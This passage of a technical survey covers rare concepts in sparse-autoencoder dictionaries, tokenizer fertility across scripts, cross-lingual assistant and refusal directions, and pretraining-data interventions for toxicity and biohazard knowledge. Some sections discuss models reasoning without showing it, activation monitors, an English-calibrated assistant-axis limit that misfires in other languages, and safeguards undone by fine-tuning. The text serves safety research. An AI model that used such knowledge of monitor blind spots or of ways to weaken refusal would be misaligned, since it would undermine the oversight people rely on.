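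A token in the physics papers counted as covered if at least one dictionary entry had it among the ten tokens it promotes most strongly. The specialized dictionary covered a considerably higher share of the rare tokens than one that had continued training on general web text, and many of the gains were physics terms. Both dictionaries used the same language model, so the SAE's own training text must account for some of what dictionaries miss. The test doesn't rule out an additional effect of the model's exposure, and it counts tokens rather than concepts.

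Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. An ordinary SAE minimizes its average loss over a batch, which rare concepts barely affect. They replaced the average with

(1/t) log(average of e^(t × loss))

where a larger t gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets a quarter of the weight in an ordinary average and 95% with t = 1. With very large values of t, the dictionaries covered more of the rare tokens, and another language model could more easily predict from a written explanation when an entry would fire. The entries were also broader, which helps detection but makes it harder to change one concept precisely. The method targets text that the SAE reconstructs badly, and some of that text may be strange rather than about anything rare.

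Their practical test used a small model's classifier that had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Deleting the SAE entries that tracked gender should make the classifier rely on profession instead. The table gives its accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as male nurses.

| Entries deleted from | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
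|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | – |
| General dictionary | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized dictionary | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General dictionary cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized dictionary cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With full-sized dictionaries, retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialized version's advantage. The advantage remained only when the dictionary was too small to include important entries. Five sample biographies were enough to find the text for the specialized version, so the method takes little effort when the domain to search is already known.

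### Probes for a concept with a name

A researcher who already knows the exact concept to look for can train a probe, which has to learn only one direction. The concept doesn't compete with others for a dictionary entry, and its frequency in web text doesn't limit the probe, because the researcher can collect or write a thousand passages about even the most obscure element. A good probe for a concept that was rare in the model's training data would be evidence about the model, without the confound in Templeton and colleagues' study.

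The test passages still have to include closely related concepts, or the probe may detect only the subject they share with the target concept. A probe also can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

If a borough has no entry in the dictionary, researchers can train a probe for it and check whether a few existing entries add up to the probe's direction. If they do, the model probably represents the borough as a combination of other concepts. If they don't, and the probe still separates the borough from its neighbours, the missing entry is more likely due to the dictionary than to the model.

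### A change of priorities

Since 2024, large laboratories have moved away from trying to list everything inside a model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Some researchers question whether interpreting a model requires a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the early evidence for superposition came mostly from flaws in old architectures and weak tools, and that most single neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one image network whose last layer had seemed too mixed to interpret, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change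 in size or training data. If the same is true of language models, some of the gaps found with SAEs may come from the SAEs themselves. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. The hypothesis would also have to account for rare concepts, which may share neurons even if common ones do not.

Other tools translate activations into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which averages a model's derivatives over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer, much as a linear relational embedding does for a single relation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe improvements to it in *Circuits Updates*. Because the lens has no dictionary, rare concepts don't have to compete for entries. But its output is in tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens may show up only in fragments, as when the concept of a black hole appeared as "black"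 in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they work together, but over the previous year had shifted towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, so reading its output reveals less. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also shifted because it needs to find out what a model was thinking when it misbehaved, and it has recently put a lot of work into such investigations,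 including some into cybersecurity incidents.

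## Tokens per word across scripts and what it does to concepts

Researchers mostly study concepts in English text, where current tokenizers produce about 1.2 tokens per word. Many of the same tokenizers produce four or more tokens per word for Nepali. Nepali is also much scarcer in training data, so a concept usually appears less often in Nepali text, as well as being split into more tokens. To learn how splitting affects concepts, we have to separate its effect from the effect of having less data.

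### Measuring fertility

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

F = T / W

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. Most researchers count any text between two spaces as a word. That fails for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, so a whole Thai sentence can count as one word with a fertility of 30. A program can split the text into words first, but the fertility then depends on where it splits. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) reports a fertility of 1.82 to 2.40 for Chinese, depending on the tokenizer. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) leaves fertility undefined for such scripts and counts tokens per 100 characters.

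Counting tokens per character creates a different problem. A tokenizer that keeps both "university" and its Chinese equivalent, 大学, whole uses 0.1 tokens per character for the English word and 0.5 for the Chinese one, although it splits neither word. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, suggests counting tokens per line in texts translated line by line, which avoids both problems.

Words also differ in how much meaning they carry. The Finnish *talossani* means "in my house", so using three tokens for it is no worse than using one for each of the three English words. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports the figures below, which come from running six tokenizers on translations of the same sentences.

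| Language | Average tokens per word | Lowest and highest tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.46 | 1.31–1.61 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55–1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88–2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16–3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61–3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29–5.73 |

The choice of tokenizer hardly matters for English but matters a great deal for Greek, where the figure of 5.73 tokens per word comes from Qwen3. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3 has 151,000 entries and splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into nine tokens, while Llama 3.3 has 128,000 and splits it into four because more of its entries are useful for Ukrainian.

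The spread is even wider for Nepali. Regmi and colleagues measured 10.97 tokens per word with GPT-2's tokenizer, 6.98 with GPT-4's and 2.32 with GPT-4o's, while English stayed between 1.23 and 1.28 with all three. GPT-2's tokens cover only 1.66 bytes of Nepali on average. Each character in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali and Hindi, takes three bytes, so most of these tokens are fragments of a single character.

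Average fertility also doesn't show how a tokenizer treats common words. A fertility of 2 could mean that every word takes two tokens, or that half the words take one and the rest take three. Nayeem and colleagues therefore count how many of a language's 1,000 most common words stay whole. English had by far the most whole words and Hindi had the fewest. Chinese also kept many words whole, although it had the highest fertility of the four languages for which they measured both.

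### Words cut at vowel signs

A tokenizer trained on little Nepali text learns few Nepali merges, which can raise its fertility (tokens per word). Regmi and colleagues twice added Nepali text to their own tokenizer's corpus, but fertility did not change because the cause was a step that comes before byte-pair encoding.

That step, the pre-tokenizer, cuts the text into chunks, and byte-pair encoding can merge symbols only within a chunk. This prevents tokens that span words, like "the cat". Many models still use the rule from GPT-2, which defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. The rule relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a category, such as letter or mark. English vowels are letters, but Devanagari is an abugida, a type of script in which each consonant letter comes with a default vowel, and a mark attached to the letter replaces that vowel with another.

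The word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") has six characters, alternating between letters (n, p, l) and vowel marks (e, ā, ī). Each mark interrupts the run of letters, so GPT-2's rule splits the word into six one-character chunks. Merges cannot cross chunks, so the word takes at least six tokens however common it is. Changing `\p{L}+` to `[\p{L}\p{M}]+` makes the rule match marks as well as letters, which keeps the whole word in one chunk.

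Regmi and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any text s,

tokens(s) ≥ chunks(s)

because every merge joins two neighbours inside one chunk and so leaves at least one token there. The bound needs no training, only a count of chunks. For Nepali it is 4.67 tokens per word with letters only and 1.14 with marks included.

They then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 65,536 entries and was trained on a corpus that was half English and half the other language.

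| Language | Lower bound, letters only | Trained, letters only | Trained, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

With letters only, every tokenizer ended up within about 2% of its bound, because the pre-tokenizer had left almost nothing to merge. Raising the share of Nepali in the corpus from 5% to 95% changed Nepali fertility by 1.7% with letters only and by 33.9% with marks included. Including marks also raised English fertility slightly, from 1.276 to 1.303 tokens per word, because whole Nepali words now took up some of the vocabulary.

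The problem affects all 17 abugidas that Regmi and colleagues checked. The letters-only rule makes 1.47 times as many chunks in Tibetan and 9.02 times as many in Thai. It makes no difference in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. The rule seems to have little effect on modern Arabic and Hebrew prose, which usually omits vowel marks, but in a sample with the marks written out, the number of chunks rose more than sixfold. Of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that Regmi and colleagues could classify, 63.3% use the letters-only rule.

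The bound of 4.67 applies to GPT-2's exact rule. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word because its rule allows one non-letter at the start of a run, so it splits *nepālī* into four chunks instead of six. A rule that accepts marks doesn't guarantee a low count. DeepSeek-V3's rule accepts them, but its tokenizer still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its corpus.

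### A third of the mentions, or the same number in more pieces

What fertility does to a concept's exposure depends on whether developers fix the number of tokens or the set of documents.

Suppose they allot a fixed number of tokens to Nepali, and with 1.58 tokens per word the model would meet a certain concept 1,000 times. With 4.78 tokens per word, the same allotment covers fewer words, and the mentions fall in proportion:

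1,000 × 1.58 / 4.78 ≈ 330

The exposure rate falls by the same factor, which could matter more. In Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, a 410-million-parameter model began to learn a fact at about 2.6 appearances per billion tokens. A Nepali fact that appears four times per billion tokens with the better tokenizer would appear only 1.3 times with the other one. If the threshold were similar for Nepali, the model would learn the fact only with the better tokenizer.

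If the developers instead train on a fixed set of documents, the concept still appears 1,000 times, but the documents take three times as many tokens. Mentions and competing information both drop per token, but neither changes per byte of text. The early layers must do more detokenization. For familiar words the increase should be moderate, since each piece beyond the third added less than one layer in Busigin and Pinter's tests.

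A model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, is also fixed in tokens. A window of 8,000 tokens holds about 5,100 Nepali words at the lower fertility and 1,700 at the higher one, where clues from earlier in a document drop out of the window sooner.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. That is true only of the attention steps, and only if the model processes each document in one piece. The compute for the feed-forward steps grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

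Which case applies probably depends on the language. Developers have more English text than they can use, so the token budget limits how much they include. For Nepali, they may well use every suitable document they can find, in which case high fertility doesn't change the number of mentions.

### Splitting or scarcity

Languages with high fertility get worse results. Lundin and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on ten models whose tokenizers they could examine. For each model and each of five subjects, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility. All 50 lines sloped downwards, and 12 slopes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

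Lundin and colleagues point out that languages with little training data also tend to have high fertility, and that their regressions can't separate the two. Results from two of the models they tested suggest that the tokenizer explains only part of the gap in scores between English and the African languages. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, with the same tokenizer, but trained it to reason at length before answering. V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored 22.9 points lower, which makes the gap about a third smaller.

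The strongest correlation comes from Latin. *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026) compared encoders, models that read a text in both directions at once, on tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, had a correlation of −0.938 with part-of-speech scores. Taken at face value, differences in fertility would account for 88% of the variation in those scores.

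But these models differ in much more than their tokenizers. The five that did best at this task were the five trained specifically on Latin. A tokenizer built from Latin text splits Latin words less, and the model that uses it has usually been trained on more Latin. McCarthy therefore warns that fertility partly measures how much a model's training corpus overlaps with the test language. McCarthy's own model, LAMB, doesn't fit the pattern. Its tokenizer deliberately splits off grammatical endings, and its most frequent tokens are endings such as -a, -e and -is, yet it had the highest scores on two of the three test sets. So where a tokenizer splits a word may matter as much as how often it splits it.

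Latin names give another reason for doubt. BERT-base-cased, an English model, split them into more than three tokens on average, the most of any general-purpose model in the comparison. It still recognized people, places and groups better than the newer ModernBERT-base.

*On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) found a weak trend of the same kind for parsing, which means working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Scores fell slightly as fertility rose, except in models with no information about word positions. In English, those models scored about 14 out of 100, compared with 87 for the best type of model, so they may have parsed too poorly for fertility to make a difference.

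Comparing different tokenizers within one language avoids most of this confusion. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and included 29 of the tokenizers in the main analysis. For each of 31 languages, Meister tested whether the models that split its text into more tokens also predicted it worse. Meister measured loss in bits per byte of text because loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers.

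An increase of one standard deviation in fertility was associated with an increase in loss of 0.018 bits per byte, about 1.5% of a typical loss of 1.2. Scarcity can't explain this, because the amount of text in a language did not vary. The effect is small, and the link between fertility and accuracy on grammatical test sentences was not significant. Exposure may still explain part of the effect. Meister fixed the length of training in tokens, so a model that needed more tokens for the same text probably read less of it.

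Lower fertility doesn't always help. One tokenizer in the study, designed to treat all languages equally, had nearly the lowest fertility and the smallest inequality between languages, but its model had one of the higher losses among comparable models. Meister's untested explanation is that the tokenizer reserved many vocabulary entries for scarce languages, and these entries came up so rarely in training that the model learned poor vectors for them. If so, splitting words into fewer pieces can make each piece rarer, which leaves the model with fewer pieces to combine but poorer vectors for them.

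When Meister included languages that neither the tokenizers nor the models had seen in training, the relationship reversed, and higher fertility went with lower loss. A tokenizer without suitable entries falls back on single bytes, and the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If the tokenizer has entries from similar languages, it produces longer tokens, and the model assigns high probability to text in the wrong language.

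A small experiment by Regmi and colleagues best separates the causes. They trained three 268-million-parameter models on Nepali and English. Two got the same number of tokens and differed only in the pre-tokenizer's rule, which grouped letters alone in one model and letters with marks in the other. The third used the letters-only rule but got enough extra tokens to cover the same text as the model with marks.

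| Pre-tokenizer's rule | Training tokens | Loss on Nepali (bits per byte) | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Letters only, same text as the model with marks | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |
| Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |

When both models were trained on the same number of tokens, including marks lowered the loss on Nepali by 0.0181. Giving the letters-only model the same text as the other model closed 0.0155 of that gap, or 86%. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the letters-only model reading less text, as expected from the exposure arithmetic. The remaining 0.0026 is a first estimate of the harm caused by the splitting itself.

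That remainder could be chance, because Regmi and colleagues trained each model only once. When Meister retrained the same models with different random seeds, losses typically varied by about 0.001, so a gap of 0.0026 is suggestive, though the two settings differ. The comparison also favored the letters-only model that read the same text, because it used 59% more computation to do so. This helped it on English, where both rules split words identically, but it still did worse on Nepali. Splitting therefore probably does some harm beyond reducing exposure, and that harm is probably greater than 0.0026.

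Other controlled studies have had mixed results. Meister describes a study in which Rust and colleagues (2021) replaced a shared multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language. Performance improved on nearly every task, and the change of tokenizer mattered about as much as the language's share of the training data. Ali and colleagues (2024) trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that fertility did not reliably predict performance.

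### Features that several languages share

All of this concerns predictions and test scores. A concept's representation depends a good deal on whether the model uses the same feature for it in every language. If it does, a million English mentions also train the feature that a Nepali text activates, and it hardly matters whether there are 1,000 Nepali mentions or 330. The model would need Nepali text mainly to learn which Nepali words activate it. If the model keeps separate features, it has to learn the Nepali one from the Nepali mentions alone.

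Early examples suggested that models share concepts across scripts. In the dictionary of features that Templeton and colleagues made for Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated on passages about the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek. The concept heads that Feucht, Todd and colleagues studied carried the concept "child" from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one.

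*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reviews later work, which is less uniform. Dumas and colleagues (2025) partly separated the concept from the output language by copying activations between translation prompts. Kargaran and colleagues (2025) found that in models trained mostly on English, middle-layer representations of other languages often align with the English ones. Maraia and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors taken from English logic puzzles also worked in other languages.

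Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes in many languages and found that the probes' directions were less similar for languages with less data. Kim and Kang (2026) found that directions for an "evil" persona transfer better from languages with more data to languages with less than the reverse. If a model had one fully shared direction, it shouldn't matter which language researchers extract it from. The asymmetry could arise if a language with little data gives a noisier estimate of a shared direction, or if its own direction is only partly the same.

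### The assistant direction in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues' own study tests sharing directly, with one direction in 31 languages. They used Qwen3-32B, which supports more than 100 languages. The direction, which Lu and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 as the Assistant Axis, separates the model's normal behaviour as a helpful assistant from its behaviour when it plays a character:

direction = (average activation as assistant) − (average activation in character)

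The researchers had another model translate instructions for 30 roles, such as a soldier, a hedonist or a genie, and 50 questions into every language. Qwen3 answered the questions with and without a role. The researchers kept the answers in which it fully played the role, averaged the activations over all tokens of each answer, and computed the direction in a middle layer separately for each language.

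The cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Random variation in the answers explains little of the low Swahili figure. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the two languages shared the same direction, this much noise would lower the similarity between them only to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. No native speakers checked the translations, so bad translations could also have lowered the figures.

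Similarity was higher in languages with more training text. Yoo and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because Qwen's training data is secret. Languages with more than 1% of the pages had an average similarity of 0.846, those with 0.1 to 1% had 0.777, and those with less had 0.577. The direction was also longer in languages with more text, which means the assistant and the characters were further apart. The pattern held in two other models, though it was weaker in Llama 3.3 70B.

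Languages with little text also have high fertility, so the researchers put both into one regression.

| | Similarity to English | Length of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with language share | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Correlation with fertility | −0.875 | −0.755 |
| Effect of language share, fertility held constant | 0.485 | 0.758 |
| Effect of fertility, language share held constant | −0.429 | not significant |

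Language share mattered more than fertility in both cases, but only slightly more for similarity. On its own, fertility predicted similarity better than language share did. The regression rules out fertility as the main cause of the differences in length, but doesn't settle what causes the differences in direction.

Common Crawl is a rough substitute for Qwen3's training data. The tokenizer's corpus may be closer to the real mixture, in which case fertility partly reflects data scarcity that the Common Crawl figure misses, and some of fertility's apparent effect is an effect of data. To include Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, Yoo and colleagues measured fertility in tokens per character, but this makes Chinese seem heavily split even where its words are kept whole. With these four languages excluded and fertility measured in tokens per word, the effect of language share on similarity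 was 0.649.

### The averaging problem

As with "reticulum", averaging over all tokens dilutes information found mainly at a word's last token, so the averaging alone could in principle produce such differences.

Suppose the last token of each word carries the full difference d between assistant and character, and the other tokens carry none. With a fertility of F tokens per word, the average difference is d/F, so the direction vector gets shorter as fertility rises but still points the same way. Averaging should therefore mainly affect the vector's length, but fertility had no significant effect on length once language share was held constant. Fertility's remaining effect was on the angle, which averaging would change only indirectly, by making the signal weaker relative to the noise.

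So averaging is unlikely to be the main explanation, although 30 languages is a small sample for separating two related causes. Recomputing each direction from the last token of every word would be a more direct check. The researchers did run a control that cut each answer to its first 96 tokens, but it doesn't solve the problem because, by Ovcharov's measurements, 96 Qwen3 tokens make nearly 80 words of English but only 17 of Greek.

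### Why Chinese doesn't fit

The Chinese direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any language with plenty of data. It should have been closer, because Chinese is among the most common languages in Common Crawl and surely more common still in the training data of Qwen's Chinese developer. Its average similarity to the 29 languages other than English was also low, at 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 among themselves.

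The Chinese direction was also the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. So Qwen3 separates the assistant from the characters more sharply in Chinese than in any other language, but in a different direction. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant is partly defined by following rules, since Qwen3 models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese even though they have learned the facts. When they translated the directions into words with the Jacobian lens, "adherence" was among the top words at the assistant end of the Chinese direction. They couldn't test the explanation because they didn't have the training data.

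Concept directions in Swahili and Chinese both have low similarity to those in English. This may be because Swahili has too little training data to form a strong, well-defined direction, while Chinese has enough to develop a strong direction of its own. Similarity to English is therefore a poor measure of how clean a representation is, and a probe or steering test in the language itself would be better.

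The directions still had a lot in common. In 26 of the 31 languages, the lens's top word was "recommendations" or "policies". In a sparse autoencoder, one dictionary entry was among the ten closest to the assistant end in 28 languages. The closest entries aren't always informative, however. The one entry that appeared at the character end in all 31 languages responds to dates, according to its automatic label.

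A limit set using English text may not suit other languages, even where the direction it applies to carries over. Lu and colleagues used English text to set a lower limit for how far the model should stay towards the assistant end. On average, ordinary assistant answers lie above this limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and furthest below in the languages with the least data. A monitor using that limit would flag normal behaviour in Swahili as a departure from the assistant.

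### Refusal directions

Studies seem to contradict each other about whether languages share a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. According to Yoo and colleagues' review, Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, and Stein and colleagues (2026) used English refusal directions to make models refuse harmful requests more often across languages. But Oppong and colleagues (2026) found that the English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages.

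The choice of languages could account for much of this. Wang and colleagues' title limits the claim to "safety-aligned languages", meaning languages in which developers have trained the model to refuse. African languages rarely get much of that training. Similarly, the assistant direction agrees closely across well-covered languages but much less in those with little training data.

Steering is also a lenient test of whether two languages share a direction. A push of size α along the English direction moves the activations along the local direction by α times the cosine between the two. At a cosine of 0.577, the average for the assistant direction in the scarcest languages, 58% of the push still goes along the local direction. A stronger push can make up for the rest but causes more side effects. English vectors can therefore work in a language whose own direction is quite different, so both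 sets of findings can be right.

### Changing the tokenizer and keeping the text

None of the studies of directions varied the tokenizer and the amount of text separately. Regmi and colleagues did so with three models, but they measured loss rather than representations. To apply the same design to representations, researchers could train two models on the same Nepali and English documents, one with the letters-only rule and one with marks included, and look for the same concepts in both. If the Nepali directions differ from the English ones because Nepali text is scarce, the two models should show equal similarity between the languages. If they differ because the tokenizer splits Nepali words, the similarity should be lower with the letters-only rule. A third model with the better tokenizer but only a third of the Nepali documents would show how much the lost mentions matter.

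Meister has released all the models from the tokenizer experiments, and their training data includes languages such as Tamil, Bengali and Thai. Researchers could extract the Tamil and English directions for a simple concept from each model, such as whether a sentence is about food, and check whether the two move apart as Tamil fertility rises. The models are small and have no chat training, so they have no assistant direction to compare. The measurements should use the last token of each word to avoid the averaging problem.

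According to Meister's summary, Soler and colleagues (2024) found that splits between the meaningful parts of a word tend to give better representations than splits that cut through its root. By that standard, cutting Nepali at every vowel sign is about as bad as a split can be, because it breaks up nearly every root. Testing this split also changes both the number of tokens and the position of the cuts, so a complete experiment would need a third tokenizer that makes just as many cuts but places them between meaningful parts as far as possible.

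## Toxicity and hazards when training data is changed

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data so that models have less of it to imitate. Filtering also leaves models with fewer examples for learning what toxicity is. Li and colleagues, whose toy experiment linked scarce data to entangled features, tested whether adding toxic text would give a language model a better representation of toxicity, which might make toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

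### Adding 4chan posts

The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, each on the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages (about 20 billion tokens). They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussions, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random seeds.

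A separate probe trained on each attention head tested how well the models represented toxicity. The probes classified statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection about minority groups that people had rated for toxicity. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean one (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18 points). The 4chan model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters because the steering method changes only a few of the best heads.

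Li and colleagues describe the result as a less entangled representation, but probe accuracy shows only how easily a probe can read a concept. They didn't measure the angles between the toxicity direction and other features.

For steering, they picked 30 heads and pushed the heads' activations away from toxicity while the model generated text. The prompts came from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic service rated each output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

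| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, at nearly the same loss. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the steered clean model.

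The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 10% model gives about the same loss as strong steering of the clean model (2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 10% model is less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Strong steering raises the 10% model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Lower entanglement should have meant fewer side effects, unless the same setting steers the 10% model more strongly.

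Including 4chan data in training also helped when Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.86 for the clean model, 27.45 with 10% 4chan data, 26.88 with 15% and 29.34 with 20%. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, where the clean model scored 39.27 and the 10% model 37.62. With strong steering, the clean model produced harmful text for 46% of 200 adversarial prompts and the 10% model for 38.5%, a difference of only 15 prompts, which could be chance.

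### What else 4chan could have changed

Besides being more toxic than web pages, 4chan posts contain more slang, quarrels and politics, any of which might help a model tell a hostile remark from a neutral one. The posts may also have made the training data more varied. Among checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%. Adding the same number of posts from a polite forum would help separate these effects. ToxiGen's statements don't look much like forum posts, though, so the probes were probably detecting more than forum style.

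Li and colleagues compared probes in the models trained on 0% and 25% toxic data, but steering worked best in the model trained on 10%, so they didn't show that the model with the best probes was the easiest to steer.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare concepts. A 10% share of this corpus is about two billion tokens, or 40 million posts if a post averages 50 tokens. Even the smallest addition, 5%, was about a billion tokens. The clean model had also seen some toxic text, since no filter catches everything in a web corpus. All the models were therefore far beyond the few hundred exposures at which models begin to learn some facts, so the experiment can't locate a threshold. The number of toxic posts and their share of the data also rose together, so their effects can't be separated.

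The models were small by current standards and were trained on only about a hundredth as much text as the OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues studied. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens might learn toxicity well enough from the little toxic text that filters miss.

### Training on safe text alone

Larger experiments also suggest that some exposure to harmful material is useful, but they don't support leaving the material unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harm and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and a further round of training on maths problems, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training.

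| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to harmful patterns because its training data contained hardly any. Their rewritten text exposed models to these patterns while giving them less harm to imitate. In one rewritten passage, a parent explains to a child why a postcard of a lynching is painful to look at. Since the additions also taught the models what to do, the improvement can't all come from a better representation of harm.

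In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of text but varied when they first appeared in training. Training on safe text throughout again produced the least safe base models. Probes separated safe from harmful text best when the added text appeared from the start of pretraining, especially if a special tag marked harmful passages. Starting earlier also means more exposures to the added text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the number of exposures. The tag also trains the model directly to recognize harm.

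The models with the cleanest separation weren't always the safest. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the additions started 20% or 60% of the way through training. Starting them early worked best with a sampling method that drops any continuation likely to lead to the harm tag. That method depends on the model's ability to recognize harm, so it should benefit more than ordinary sampling does from a cleaner representation.

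### Removing knowledge of a hazard

Some harms depend on knowledge that few documents contain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering could keep a model from acquiring such knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and filtered out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more words from a list of technical terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Many of these were harmless. A classifier that reviewed the documents flagged in the final training stage cleared nearly half of them.

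The filtered models scored close to chance when rating each possible answer to a specialist question separately, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. They estimated that these models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazard.

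Both this work and the 4chan experiment start from the observation that training a model to behave well usually leaves its earlier knowledge in place. Li and colleagues strengthen the representation so that developers can control it, while O'Brien and colleagues prevent the model from learning the material at all.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the right response to a harm depends on whether it stems from knowledge or propensity. A model can write an insult using ordinary words and no rare facts. Filtering toxic text therefore removes examples that help a model recognize toxicity, but leaves it able to produce toxic text. Li and colleagues' clean model, for instance, still scored 41.40 on ToxiGen. A dangerous technical procedure depends on precise facts, and a model that never met them can't easily reconstruct them. This hypothesis fits both sets of results, but neither study tested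 it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

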